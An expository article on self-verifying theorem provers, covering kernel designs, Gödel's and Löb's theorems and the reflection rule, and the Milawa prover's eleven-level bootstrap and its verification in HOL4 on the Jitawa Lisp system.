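# Proof-producing reflection and self-verification in interactive theorem provers

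## Proof assistants, kernels and what they cannot prove about themselves

An interactive theorem prover, or proof assistant, is a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks every step against the rules of a fixed logic. The user states a theorem and works towards a proof with high-level commands called tactics. Rewriting, decision procedures and automatic search fill in much of the routine reasoning. The provers in wide use differ mainly in their logic. HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL implement higher-order logic, in which one can quantify over functions and sets as well as individual objects. Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean implement dependent type theories, in which a proof is a term of the language and checking the proof means checking the term's type. ACL2 and its predecessor Nqthm implement first-order logics close to the programming language Lisp.

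People use proof assistants when a mistake would be serious or hard to see. Myreen (2019), in *Computational Reflection, Theorem Provers and Verification*, lists the four-colour theorem (in Coq), the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing (in HOL Light), the seL4 operating-system kernel (in Isabelle/HOL) and the C compiler CompCert (in Coq). Nobody reads such proofs in as much detail as the prover checks them, so trusting the result means trusting the prover. Several groups have therefore used provers to verify provers, and in some cases a prover to verify itself. How much this can establish depends on what one has to trust and on two theorems of mathematical logic.

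### Kernels and the two main designs

A prover is a large program, but only its kernel, the small part that checks every proof step, can produce a theorem. The tactics, simplifier and search tools select which kernel operations to call, so a mistake in them leads to an error message rather than a false theorem. Designers therefore keep kernels short. Myreen counts 544 lines of source code for HOL Light's kernel. An earlier count by Myreen and Davis, in *A verified runtime for a verified theorem prover*, put the same kernel at 400 lines and that of Milawa, a prover that checks stronger versions of itself, at 2,000.

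Robin Milner developed one way to protect the kernel in the 1970s, while working on a system called LCF. The first version, Stanford LCF, stored whole proofs and kept running out of memory. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, recalls that dozens of researchers shared a machine that could address little more than a megabyte. In the next version, Edinburgh LCF, Milner kept the theorems and discarded the proofs. To make this safe, he made "theorem" a protected data type in the programming language ML. Only the functions that implement the axioms and inference rules can construct values of this type. The function for modus ponens, for example, takes a theorem p ⇒ q and a theorem p and returns the theorem q, and it fails on any other input. ML's type checker rejects any program that tries to make a theorem another way. According to Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory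 and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, the HOL system needs only eight primitive rules. Users can program any proof procedure on top of these without proving it correct, because a faulty procedure may fail but cannot return an invalid theorem. HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle all follow this approach, known as the LCF style.

In the other design, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, the prover writes out the complete low-level proof as an object that a small separate program can recheck. Rocq fits this design with almost no extra work, since proof objects are part of its calculus. A sceptic can write the checker herself and then has to trust only her own program and the logic. An LCF-style prover, as Paulson grants, gives her no certificate to check, so she must trust its kernel. But this difference is more a matter of habit than of principle. Harrison reports that Wong modified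 HOL in 1993 to log every primitive inference, so that an outside program could replay the proof.

A prover with a small kernel can still have a large trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct before a checked theorem can be trusted. Carneiro (2019), in *Metamath Zero*, points out that a kernel usually runs in the same program as a great deal of other code. If that program is written in C++, undefined behaviour in any part of it may make the whole run go wrong, including the kernel. His checker therefore runs as a separate process, which the operating system protects from the other code.

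### Four questions in one

"Is this prover correct?" runs together four questions, and a good answer to one leaves the others open.

One question is whether the logic is sound, meaning that every statement it can prove is true in the intended model. This is a mathematical question. For higher-order logic, Andy Pitts gave a set-theoretic semantics and showed that the primitive rules are sound under it. Carneiro worries least about this question, because logicians have long studied the standard systems and understand how they relate to one another.

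Another question is whether the kernel is faithful to the logic, accepting only what the rules allow. Even if the logic is sound, a kernel that mishandles the renaming of variables can accept invalid proofs. Careful reading can catch many errors in a program of a few hundred lines, but formal work can still find more. According to Harrison, von Wright found a few errors and obscurities in HOL's logical core when he defined the notion of a HOL proof inside HOL in 1994.

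The compiled program may also behave differently from its source code. The kernel may have 400 lines, but Myreen and Davis estimate that the source distributions of the OCaml and Common Lisp systems that run such kernels take up 15 to 50 megabytes, and these systems also need C compilers and libraries. Myreen cites a 2011 study by Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr, who spent three years testing C compilers on randomly generated programs. They reported more than 325 unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code on valid input. The verified part of CompCert was the only place where about six years of processor time turned up no wrong-code errors. Most kernels run on ML or Lisp compilers, so the study is only indirect evidence about provers, but it leaves little reason to assume that an unverified compiler is free of such bugs.

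Finally, Myreen and Davis concede that even a proof that a processor design implements its instruction set cannot ensure that the factory made the chip correctly or that nothing interferes with it while it runs. Carneiro lists successively lower levels at which a correctness proof could stop: a logical rendering of the code, the code itself with a formal semantics for its language, the machine code, the logic gates, and the fabrication process. He chooses to stop at machine code because a proof about one chip design is useful only to people who have that chip, and most manufacturers of consumer hardware do not publish their designs.

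None of the four questions concerns the statement of the theorem. Lecturers at the University of New South Wales give students seven reasons why a machine-checked result may still be wrong. Six concern hardware, software and logic, and the seventh is that the theorem may not mean what the reader thinks. Paulson ranks wrong definitions and statements as the most important concern. His worst examples come from computer security, where he finds that people have often formalised protocols in a dubious way that favours the result they wanted. This matters for self-verification, where the theorem has the form "this program accepts only valid proofs" and someone has to write down what the program does and what counts as valid.

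### Formulas as data

To prove anything of that form inside a prover, one needs to treat formulas and proofs as objects, which is done by quotation. For example, the Lisp expression (+ n '1) has the value 6 when n is 5. Its quotation is a small tree whatever the value of n, with the symbol + at the front, followed by the symbol n and the quoted number 1. Myreen and Davis represent such trees in HOL4 with a data type that has only three cases (numbers, symbols and pairs). One can ask how many symbols the tree contains or whether n occurs in it, questions that make no sense for the number 6. For a formula φ, ⌜φ⌝ denotes φ as data of this kind. Gödel used numbers for this purpose in 1931, but any sufficiently rich kind of data will do.

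A proof is then also data, for instance a list of quoted formulas in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A program can check whether a given list p is a proof of ⌜φ⌝, and a theory T with a modest amount of arithmetic can express this relation, written Prov(p, ⌜φ⌝). The provability predicate □φ abbreviates "there is a p such that Prov(p, ⌜φ⌝)".

φ and □φ are easy to confuse. If φ is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, then φ is a claim about numbers, whereas □φ is the claim that some list of formulas is a proof of φ in T. Inferring φ from □φ requires assuming that T does not prove falsehoods. If φ is ⊥, a fixed false statement such as 0 = 1, then □⊥ amounts to "T is inconsistent". Its negation ¬□⊥, which logicians write as Con(T), is the usual way to express T's consistency inside T.

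Three facts about □ do most of the work in what follows. Logicians call them the derivability conditions.

- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- T proves □φ → □□φ.

The first holds because an actual proof is a finite object that T can check by a finite calculation. The second is that modus ponens works on quoted proofs. The third is that the first is itself a theorem of T, and it is the hardest to establish.

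### Two things called reflection

The word "reflection" has two meanings in this literature, and they pull in different directions.

A reflection principle is the statement □φ → φ, "if φ is provable, then φ", for one formula or for all formulas. Solomon Feferman coined the term in 1962 for axioms that express trust in a system of axioms. Adding such a principle to a theory T makes T stronger. When φ is ⊥, the principle is Con(T), the statement that T is consistent. Harrison describes how Turing and Feferman studied the chains of ever stronger theories that result from repeatedly adding such statements.

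Computational reflection aims to speed up proofs. Suppose the goal is an equation between two long sums, a₁ + … + aₙ = b₁ + … + bₙ, where the right side is a rearrangement of the left. In the LCF style, a tactic would apply the associative and commutative laws many times. With reflection, one instead writes a function that takes the quoted equation, compares the two lists of summands and returns true or false. One then proves, once, that whenever the function returns true, the equation is provable. After that, running the function replaces the long proof. In symbols, one proves DP(⌜φ⌝) → □φ for the decision procedure DP, and afterwards only evaluates DP(⌜φ⌝).

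Boyer and Moore built something like this into Nqthm in 1981, without using □. They defined an evaluation function that returns the value of a quoted expression under a given assignment to its variables. To add a new simplifier, a user had to prove that it never changes this value. Tarski proved that no consistent logic of this kind can define such an evaluation function for its entire language, so a prover can define one only for a limited class of formulas.

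It is less clear how often anyone needs the speed. Harrison complained in 1995 that critics called the LCF style inefficient without offering case studies. He took what he considered a hard case, binary decision diagrams (a compact representation of Boolean functions, used in hardware verification), and implemented them with primitive inferences only. They ran about 40 times slower than a direct implementation, a slowdown he called significant but not outrageous.

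### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem sets the first limit on what a prover can establish about its own logic. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, give an exact version that they have checked in Lean 4. Let T be a theory in the language of arithmetic that meets three requirements:

- a mechanical test decides which formulas are axioms of T (in their terms, T is Δ₁-definable);
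- T is at least as strong as IΣ₁, which has the basic laws of addition and multiplication, plus induction for statements of the form "there is a number such that…" followed by a condition that a bounded search can decide;
- T is consistent.

Then T does not prove Con(T). Richer logics such as higher-order logic can express this much arithmetic, so the theorem applies to them too. Earlier machine-checked proofs of the theorem either stayed abstract or used reasoning outside arithmetic, and Saitou and Noguchi know of none before theirs that stays inside arithmetic throughout.

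Their proof goes by way of a general result. It holds for any predicate □ that meets the three derivability conditions, in any theory with fixed points, meaning that for each property θ of quoted formulas there is a sentence that T proves equivalent to "θ holds of ⌜this very sentence⌝". On the same assumptions they obtain Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

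By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only if it already proves φ, in which case the principle is of no use. The theorem does not assume that T is consistent, since an inconsistent T proves everything. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where φ is ⊥. The formula □⊥ → ⊥ is Con(T), so if T proves it, T proves ⊥.

Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from applying Gödel's theorem to T + ¬φ, the theory T with "not φ" as an extra axiom.

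1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves ¬φ → ¬□φ, so T + ¬φ proves ¬□φ.
2. If T + ¬φ proves ⊥, then T proves φ; this is ordinary proof by contradiction. The argument only rearranges proofs, so T can carry it out on quoted ones. Hence T proves that if φ has no proof in T, then T + ¬φ is consistent: ¬□φ → Con(T + ¬φ).
3. By steps 1 and 2, T + ¬φ proves Con(T + ¬φ), its own consistency.
4. One extra axiom does not disturb Gödel's first two requirements, so T + ¬φ must fail the remaining one. It is inconsistent, and therefore T proves φ.

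Step 2 is easy to overlook because ¬□φ is about proofs in T, whereas Gödel's theorem requires a statement about proofs in T + ¬φ. *Gödel II and Löb's theorem*, an article on the forum LessWrong, leaves a gap by going directly from step 1 to the inconsistency of T + ¬φ. The origin of the argument is uncertain. George Boolos credited Saul Kripke, while Koskensilta (2012), in *Kreisel, Löb, and G2*, had always associated it with Georg Kreisel. Smorynski (2012), in *Kreisel, Löb, and G2*, reports that he found the proof independently in about 1974, heard from Dana Scott that Kreisel had discovered it long before, and then heard from Kreisel that he had never seen it.

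Both theorems depend on how one writes the provability predicate. In J. B. Rosser's variant, a proof p of φ counts only if no q up to p is a proof of ¬φ. If T is consistent, the same formulas are provable in Rosser's sense as in the ordinary sense. Yet T proves that ⊥ is not provable in Rosser's sense. T has a proof of ¬⊥, with code number p₀. That proof rules out every candidate proof of ⊥ from p₀ upwards, and T can check one by one that none of the finitely many numbers below p₀ codes a proof of ⊥. This does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because Rosser's predicate violates at least one of the derivability conditions. The meaning of a claim that a system proves its own consistency therefore depends on how the claim defines "provable".

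By Löb's theorem, T cannot prove □φ → φ unless it already proves φ. The theorem does not block the corresponding rule, "once T has proved □φ, conclude φ", which computational reflection needs as its last step if the procedure's correctness theorem is about provability. The implication could be used with □φ as a hypothesis, whereas the rule applies only after T has proved □φ. Harrison shows that the rule adds no new theorems to T if T is 1-consistent, meaning that every statement T proves of the form "there is a p that passes such-and-such a check" is true. Consistency alone is not enough. By Gödel's theorem, T + ¬Con(T) is consistent if T is, but it proves its own inconsistency, and the rule would turn that into a proof of ⊥.

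Even in a 1-consistent theory, a problem arises when the definition of "provable" includes the reflection rule. Harrison notes that proofs using the rule call for a new predicate □₁, proofs using the rule for □₁ call for □₂, and so on. A single predicate for the whole tower that met the three derivability conditions would give □□φ → □φ for every φ. Löb's theorem would then yield □φ, and 1-consistency would yield φ itself, for every φ. A strictly stronger theory can prove the reflection principle for a weaker one. Projects that prove a prover's logic sound must therefore use additional logical strength or settle for a weaker conclusion.

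Löb's theorem also creates a problem for an agent that acts on proofs. Suppose a program takes an action only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe, and it must decide whether to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same T. The natural argument for approval is that the successor will act only on proofs of safety, so its actions will be safe. This inference uses an instance of □φ → φ, with "action a is safe" for φ, and by Löb's theorem T proves that instance only if it already proves that a is safe. The agent would thus have to settle the safety of each possible action in advance, although the reason to build the successor was to find proofs the agent had not found. Writers on AI alignment call this the Löbian obstacle. It arises even when the successor is an exact copy of the agent.

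### A bug that proves its own absence

Self-verification also involves a circularity that does not depend on Gödel's or Löb's theorems. If a bug lets a kernel accept 0 = 1, the kernel can also be made to accept a proof that it has no bugs, because everything follows from 0 = 1. In *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch*, Carneiro (2019) warns that someone may exploit a theorem prover's bug in this way. He grants that a bootstrap, in which a prover checks the proof of its own correctness, gives a much greater guarantee than having no such proof. But the prover stays in the trusted base, and the best remedy he sees is to make the bootstrap small enough for people to inspect easily.

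In his own project, a reader needs to inspect only the checker's binary and the statement of the correctness theorem. There is no need to inspect the compiler that produced the binary, because the theorem is about the binary itself, or the proof, however long, because the checker verifies it.

How much the circularity matters in practice depends on where the bug lies and on who writes the proof. Someone verifying a kernel in good faith has to show, rule by rule, that the code does what the logic allows, and at the faulty rule the proof will normally get stuck. It goes through only if it happens to use the very bug it should have exposed, and von Wright's experience with HOL suggests that formalisation tends to expose errors. The risk is greater if the author wants the proof accepted whether or not it is correct. Paulson imagines a contractor who cuts corners in a verified operating system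 and hides it, perhaps by tampering with how the prover displays formulas, but he thinks that designing provers against such people smacks of paranoia. In the Metamath Zero paper, Carneiro instead treats the proof file as data from a malicious stranger on the internet, so no input should make the checker misbehave. This stricter attitude takes more work, but it does not require anyone to guess the motives of whoever or whatever wrote the proof. Rechecking the correctness proof with a second, separately written program helps under either attitude, since a false proof would have to get past both, though the two would still share the logic and the statement of the theorem.

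## Milawa: a theorem prover that checks stronger versions of itself

Milawa is a theorem prover in the style of Nqthm and ACL2 that Jared Davis built for his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin. ACL2 has no small kernel, so a mistake in its rewriter or a decision procedure can lead it to accept a false statement as a theorem. LCF-style provers avoid this by making every tactic justify its result in primitive steps each time it runs. In *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, Davis (2009) asked whether one could instead prove once that an automated prover accepts only theorems, and then run it without generating those steps.

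Davis built Milawa as a chain of eleven proof checkers. Level 1 accepts only proofs in primitive steps and is short enough for people to read. Level 11 is a full prover with rewriting and case splitting. Each new level comes with a proof that it accepts only what Level 1 could prove, and the level below checks that proof. Davis used Level 11 to find these proofs but did not rely on it to check them, because an unsound prover could wrongly accept a proof of its own soundness.

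### A logic made of Lisp functions

The objects of Milawa's logic are the natural numbers, symbols, and ordered pairs of objects, which Lisp programmers call conses. About a dozen primitive functions compare, add, pair and take apart these objects. The logic has no types, and every function has a value on every input. For example, addition treats a symbol as zero. A formula is an equation between two terms, the negation of a formula, or a disjunction of two formulas. An implication A → B is short for ¬A ∨ B. A formula with variables is a claim about all their values, and the logic has no explicit quantifiers.

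Users extend Milawa's logic by defining functions, and they must prove that each recursive definition terminates. Davis and Myreen (2015) explain in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* that without this requirement, someone could define f(x) = 1 + f(x), and then f(0) = 1 + f(0) would contradict the theorem that a never equals 1 + a. For the termination proof, the user supplies a measure, an expression that gets smaller with every recursive call. Its values are ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity but cannot decrease forever. Milawa uses the ordinals below ε₀, both here and in its induction rule.

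To express "there is", the user defines a witness function. Its axiom is that if some object has a given property, the object the function returns has it. If no object has the property, the axiom does not constrain the returned value.

Every function in the logic except witness functions is also a runnable Lisp program. Davis gave up efficient features such as arrays and destructive updates to keep this correspondence simple.

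### The Level 1 checker and the kernel around it

A Milawa proof is a tree. Each node records the rule it uses, the formula it concludes, the subproofs of its premises, and any extra information, such as which terms to substitute for variables. Each rule has a small function that tests whether a node applies it correctly. For example, the Expansion rule derives A ∨ B from B. Its function checks that the node has exactly one subproof, that the node's conclusion is a disjunction whose right half is the subproof's conclusion, and that the left half is a well-formed formula.

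The Level 1 checker, `proofp`, runs the appropriate test at every node and returns true only if every test succeeds. In a 2011 talk, Myreen and Davis put its size at 100 functions and 800 lines. These functions all exist in Milawa's logic too, so the logic can express claims about its own proofs without any special encoding.

The kernel consists of `proofp` and a command loop around it. The loop accepts four commands, which submit a theorem with its proof, define a recursive function, define a witness function, and install a different proof checker (`switch`). The kernel keeps lists of the current axioms and theorems, a table of how many arguments each function takes, a table of the functions it has passed to the Lisp system, and the name of the current checker, initially `proofp`.

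When a user defines a function, the kernel adds its defining equation to the axioms and has the Lisp system compile the function. A witness function has no algorithm to compile, so its Lisp version stops with an error.

### From Level 1 to Level 2

Level 2 accepts every Level 1 step and 26 derived rules of propositional logic. One of them, Commutativity of Or, allows one to infer B ∨ A from A ∨ B. It is not a primitive rule, but it follows from two that are. By the Propositional Schema, ¬A ∨ A holds for any formula A. By Cut, one may infer B ∨ C from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C. The derivation takes two steps after the premise:

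1. A ∨ B (given)
2. ¬A ∨ A (Propositional Schema)
3. B ∨ A (Cut on lines 1 and 2, taking A for C)

At Level 2 this is one step. The saving is larger for some other rules, such as the one that regroups a disjunction to the right, which takes eight Level 1 steps. Long proofs use such rules constantly.

Davis wrote the derivation as a function in the logic, `build.commute-or`. It takes a proof of A ∨ B and returns a Level 1 proof of B ∨ A by adding the two nodes for lines 2 and 3. He calls functions of this kind builders, and he proved three theorems about each. For this one they are, provided the input is a proof that concludes a disjunction:

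- the output has the structure of a proof;
- its conclusion is the input's disjunction with the two halves exchanged;
- if `proofp` accepts the input, it accepts the output.

When one builder calls another, the proof about the caller needs only the three theorems about the called function, not its code. This let Davis work up from two-line derivations to builders for an entire rewriter.

The Level 2 checker, `level2.proofp`, builds no proofs. To check a use of the new rule, it confirms that the node has one subproof, that both the node and the subproof conclude disjunctions, and that the left half of each disjunction equals the right half of the other. It tries the 26 new tests and the old ones at every node.

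"Level 2 accepts only what Level 1 can prove" is then a formula of Milawa's logic, which Davis calls the fidelity claim:

For all x, axioms, thms and atbl, if `level2.proofp`(x, axioms, thms, atbl) is true, then there is a p with the same conclusion as x such that `proofp`(p, axioms, thms, atbl) is true.

Here axioms and thms are the lists of formulas that a proof may cite, and atbl is the table of argument counts. Because the claim covers all such lists, it still applies after the user adds new definitions. In terms of the provability predicate, the claim is Acc₂(x) → □₁φ, where Acc₂(x) means that Level 2 accepts x, φ is the conclusion of x, and □₁ is provability at Level 1.

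The logic has no existential quantifier, so Davis uses a witness function that, given φ and the lists, returns a Level 1 proof of φ if one exists. He defines φ as provable when the returned object passes `proofp` and has φ as its conclusion. If φ has no proof, no object can meet both conditions. This definition is not executable, but one can prove theorems about it.

The fidelity claim follows by induction on the tree x. Assume that Level 1 can prove the conclusions of all the subproofs of some node. If the node uses a primitive rule, applying that rule to the Level 1 proofs gives a Level 1 proof of the node's conclusion. If it uses Commutativity of Or, there is a Level 1 proof q of A ∨ B, and by the three theorems, `build.commute-or`(q) is a Level 1 proof of B ∨ A. The other 25 rules work the same way.

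The user submits the fidelity claim to the kernel as an ordinary theorem, with this argument written out as a proof in primitive steps, and `proofp` checks the proof node by node. Davis and Myreen count 421 definitions and 4,188 theorems leading up to it, about 80 per cent of them from general libraries, with proofs that take up 1.7 gigabytes. At the start, Davis was not sure that anyone could produce such a long proof in practice.

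The user must also define `proofp` inside the logic before stating the claim. The kernel accepts only a definition identical to its own code, so nobody can prove fidelity to a more permissive function with the same name.

The user can now issue the command `(switch level2.proofp)`. The kernel checks that `level2.proofp` is a defined function of four arguments and that its fidelity claim is on the list of theorems. It then records `level2.proofp` as the current checker and runs it on every proof it receives from the next command on.

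The fidelity claim is about a function in the logic, but the kernel now runs compiled Lisp code. Harrison, quoted by Myreen and Davis, called this kind of jump "a glaring leap of faith". Milawa makes the leap smaller by using the same definition for the logical and compiled versions of a function and by preventing redefinition of the kernel's functions. It still relies on the Lisp system to run the code correctly.

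### Why the kernel may accept φ

The fidelity claim concludes that φ is provable at Level 1, but the kernel adds φ itself to its list of theorems. No rule of the logic covers this step, and Milawa never proves a formula of the form □₁φ → φ. The kernel is a program that adds a formula to the list whenever the current checker accepts a proof of it, and the justification for switching to a new checker is an argument about the program made outside the logic.

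Davis's outside argument relies on people. Level 1 is so simple, he holds, that the ordinary "social process" of mathematics, in which many experts examine a proof, can establish that the program is correct and that its logic proves only truths. Trusting Level 11 then requires no more than trusting Level 1. For a single formula the reasoning is as follows:

1. The Lisp program `level2.proofp` returns true for some x whose conclusion is φ.
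2. The program agrees with the function of the same name in the logic, so Acc₂(x) is true.
3. Level 1 has proved the fidelity claim. If Level 1 proves only truths, some Level 1 proof p of φ really exists.
4. Level 1 would have accepted p, so φ was already a theorem of Level 1 and is true.

Step 3 assumes that the logic is sound, and nothing inside Milawa proves that.

Löb's theorem says that a theory proves □φ → φ only for formulas φ that it already proves. This does not prevent Milawa from proving the fidelity claim, in which the provability predicate is on the right of the arrow. If a stricter kernel had required a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true, then by Löb's theorem Milawa could not have supplied one even for an exact copy of Level 1, because it would have to prove □₁φ → φ for formulas it cannot prove. The fidelity of an exact copy is trivial to prove by taking p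 to be x.

The higher levels add no theorems. Level 11 is stronger than Level 1 only in that its proofs are shorter.

Milawa needs only one provability predicate for its whole chain of levels, whereas Harrison's reflection rule calls for an endless series of them. One is enough because the fidelity claim for every level is about `proofp`, and `switch` is a command to the kernel that never occurs inside a proof. The kernel checks the fidelity claim for Level 3 with `level2.proofp`. Because Level 2 is faithful, a Level 1 proof of that claim must also exist. Repeating the argument shows that there is a Level 1 proof that Level 11 is faithful, though it would be far too large to write out.

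Fidelity alone is a weak property. If Level 1 were inconsistent, every formula would have a Level 1 proof, so even a checker that accepts everything would be faithful.

Step 3 needs 1-consistency, the condition that Harrison gave for his reflection rule. Consistency alone would not be enough. If the kernel implemented the theory T + ¬Con(T) from the previous section, it would prove that every formula has a proof. Leaving aside the bookkeeping with lists of axioms, it would therefore prove the fidelity claim for a checker that accepts everything, and after the switch the kernel would accept 0 = 1.

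A sceptic can skip step 3 for a particular x. Davis proved fidelity using the builders, so the sceptic can run them on x to get an actual Level 1 proof p, then check p with `proofp`. This works as long as p fits in memory.

### The climb to Level 11

Because Davis had builders for everything, he could in principle have skipped the intermediate levels and emitted a single Level 1 proof of the whole prover's fidelity. He tried to make the builders produce short proofs, but the proofs were still overwhelmingly large. With intermediate levels, each fidelity proof can use the shorter steps allowed by the previous level.

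He first worked out the whole argument in ACL2, which he used only as a sketchpad, and then repeated it almost lemma for lemma in Milawa's own untrusted interface. This sometimes meant adding ACL2's features to Milawa's tactics, and he then had to verify those additions too.

The rewriter took the most work. Davis wrote a slow version that records a trace of how it reached each result, and a builder that turns the trace into a proof. He then proved that a fast version that records no trace computes the same results. Levels 9 and 10 run the fast version.

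To show the effect of the levels, Davis and Myreen built and checked a proof of one moderately hard lemma at each level. The lemma states that Milawa's evaluator for terms without variables is correct. The table gives the size of each proof in millions of conses, the pairs that make up Lisp data. A clause is a disjunction of conditions, and the tactics handle goals in this form.

| Level | What it adds | Proof size (million conses) | Time to check (seconds) |
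|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | primitive rules | none built: over 25 GB of memory was not enough | – |
| 2 | propositional rules | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | groundwork for clauses | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | traces of equalities, updating of clauses | 1,049 | 3,120 |
| 6 | core of case splitting | 426 | 2,737 |
| 7 | the full case-splitting tactic | 222 | 1,874 |
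| 8 | traces of rewriting | 171 | 1,430 |
| 9 | unconditional rewriting | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | conditional rewriting | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | all remaining tactics | 27 | 163 |

Checking time falls from almost nine hours at Level 2 to under three minutes at Level 11, though two levels are slightly slower than the one before. How much a level helps depends on the lemma; better case splitting, for example, does little for a proof that is mostly rewriting.

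Published figures for the size of the whole bootstrap differ. The 2011 talk gives 13,000 theorems, 8 gigabytes and 16 hours, while Myreen and Davis's paper from the same year describes a 4-gigabyte proof effort. Both sizes are for the same proofs, stored in different formats. The original kernel read each proof from a separate file, and the more than 15,000 files totaled 8 gigabytes. That file count is consistent with the later count of 2,081 definitions and 13,563 theorems, 15,644 in total.

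Myreen and Davis wanted their own Lisp system to have as little contact with the operating system as possible, so they put everything into one input file. Milawa's proofs are highly repetitive, and the file format lets a repeated expression be written once and then replaced by a short label. Using a single file let them share labels across all the input instead of only within each separate file, which cut the total to 4 gigabytes with about half a billion labels.

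The 16-hour figure is for Clozure Common Lisp, a fast conventional system. At his defence, Davis (2009) reported times of 13.8, 19.8 and 31.2 hours on three computers, for proof files that then totalled 9 gigabytes. Using several machines was part of his argument for trusting the result, because a hardware fault is unlikely to produce the same wrong answer on all of them. The project's web page, *Milawa*, points to instructions for rebuilding and rechecking the proofs.

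Some of this bulk comes from Milawa's design. Davis and Myreen acknowledge that an LCF-style prover can discard intermediate results, whereas Milawa's proofs must exist in full. They also expect proofs in higher-order logic to be much shorter. The bootstrap shows that a prover can justify large steps in advance, but not that this takes less work than having an LCF-style prover check every step. Nobody in this group ran that comparison.

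### Checking Milawa in HOL4

At this stage, trust in Milawa still depended on people having read Level 1 and its logic carefully, and on an unverified Common Lisp system. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (2014), a shorter paper that preceded the journal article, Myreen and Davis used HOL4 to prove that the logic is sound and that the kernel is faithful to it. They combined these results with their earlier proof about the Lisp system.

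The HOL4 formalization defines Milawa's formulas as a data type and its 13 rules of inference as a relation ⊢π φ, "φ is derivable in context π". The context lists the functions defined so far, each with its parameters, its defining text, and an interpretation, which is a HOL function on Lisp objects. A formula is valid, written ⊨π φ, if it is well formed and true for all values of its variables when each function symbol has its interpretation. A context is in order if every interpretation satisfies the corresponding definition. The soundness theorem is that, for every π and φ, if π is in order and ⊢π φ, then ⊨π φ.

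The soundness proof goes through the rules one at a time. Only the induction rule took real work, because it relies on the ordinals below ε₀ being well-founded, which Matt Kaufmann and Konrad Slind had already proved in HOL4. Consistency follows because the formula T = NIL ("true equals false") is not valid and so not derivable. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem does not rule out this consistency proof, because HOL is considerably stronger than Milawa's logic.

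Definitions were harder. Each time a user defines a function, somebody has to show that a suitable interpretation exists. Myreen and Davis obtained one by evaluating the definition as a program and proving that the user's termination proof guarantees a result. Here they met a surprise. Take the function

f(n, k) = k if n = 0, and otherwise f(n − 1, f(n − 1, k + 1)).

To prove that f terminates, one must show that the measure decreases at the outer recursive call. One argument of that call is itself a value of f, so the termination condition mentions f before f has been defined. Milawa's kernel checks such conditions in an intermediate state where f is a legal name but has no defining equation, and the formal logic had to reproduce this state.

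The verification started from the exact text of the kernel's source file, which a formally specified parser read inside HOL4. A proof-producing tool, an unverified program that emits a theorem with each result, then translated every Lisp function into an ordinary HOL function and proved that running the Lisp code gives the HOL function's value. Later proofs could then use the HOL functions and ignore the details of Lisp execution.

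They proved that `proofp` is faithful, meaning that if it accepts a proof and everything on its lists of axioms and theorems is derivable, then the conclusion is derivable. They also proved that after every command, the context is in order, every formula on the kernel's lists is derivable, and the current checker is faithful in the same sense as `proofp`.

The `switch` command could break the last of these. Myreen and Davis report that the kernel's test for a fidelity claim is enough to prevent this, and their lemmas cover each step of the informal argument above. The fidelity claim is on the theorem list, so it is derivable, and therefore true by the soundness theorem. So whenever the new checker accepts some x, a Level 1 proof with the same conclusion exists, and that conclusion is derivable because `proofp` is faithful. The HOL proof therefore establishes the assumption of step 3, which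 Milawa's logic could not prove about itself.

The 2014 paper gives the kernel's length as 2,000 lines and the 2015 article as 1,700. According to the article, running the kernel on ordinary Common Lisp takes another 300 lines, which Davis and Myreen did not verify and do not count as part of the kernel. This probably explains the difference, although the article still describes the kernel as "2,000-line" in one passage.

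Myreen already had a verified Lisp interpreter, but it was too slow and, as a 32-bit program, could not hold Milawa's data. He and Davis therefore built Jitawa, a Lisp system specifically for running Milawa. It had 7,500 lines of x86 machine code in 2011 and 8,200 by 2015. It parses input, collects garbage, and compiles each function to machine code when the user defines it, which Milawa needs because new checkers are defined during a run.

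Jitawa's compiler translates Lisp into a simple intermediate language with instructions such as "remove the top element of the stack". Jitawa stores each instruction as the short string of machine-code bytes that performs it, so it runs a compiled program by jumping to it. Myreen and Davis proved the machine code for each instruction correct once, and the correctness of any sequence of instructions followed. The formal description of what Jitawa should do takes 400 lines of HOL, and the proof takes about 30,000. The full bootstrap took five days on Jitawa, about eight times as long as on Clozure Common Lisp.

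### What the top-level theorem guarantees

The combined HOL4 theorem applies when a processor starts running Jitawa's machine code with enough memory allocated, and the input is the kernel's source text followed by a call of its main function on any argument. Under these conditions, the run always ends, either with an error message or after printing a series of lines followed by SUCCESS. In the second case, for every printed line of the form THEOREM φ, the formula φ is valid in the context created by the definitions accepted up to that point.

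"Any input" includes files written to fool the kernel and every possible series of switches. The HOL4 proof therefore doesn't need to cover Levels 2 to 11 specifically, and HOL4 did not have to process gigabytes of bootstrapping proofs. But to know what φ means, a reader of the output still has to look up the functions in the input file, because the kernel prints only a number and a name when it accepts a definition.

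Under the theorem's error clause, Jitawa may stop whenever it runs out of memory or encounters a number of 2³⁰ or more. Even a program that always stopped immediately with an error would satisfy the theorem. Davis and Myreen rule this out by running Jitawa, which completes the whole bootstrap without an error.

The theorem leaves the following on trust:

- The HOL4 model of the processor must be right. It covers only the x86 instructions that Jitawa uses. Testers compared an earlier 32-bit version extensively with real hardware, and the 64-bit version less so.
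- The actual processor must behave like the model.
- Jitawa starts from an unverified program of 200 lines of C and 200 of assembly code, which allocates memory. It reads and writes through standard C functions, and the proof assumes that these deliver the input and output correctly.
- The operating system must keep other programs from interfering.
- HOL4, the ML system under it and the computer that checked the proof must have worked, and higher-order logic must be sound.
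- The HOL4 definitions, above all the definition of a valid Milawa formula, must mean what their authors intended.

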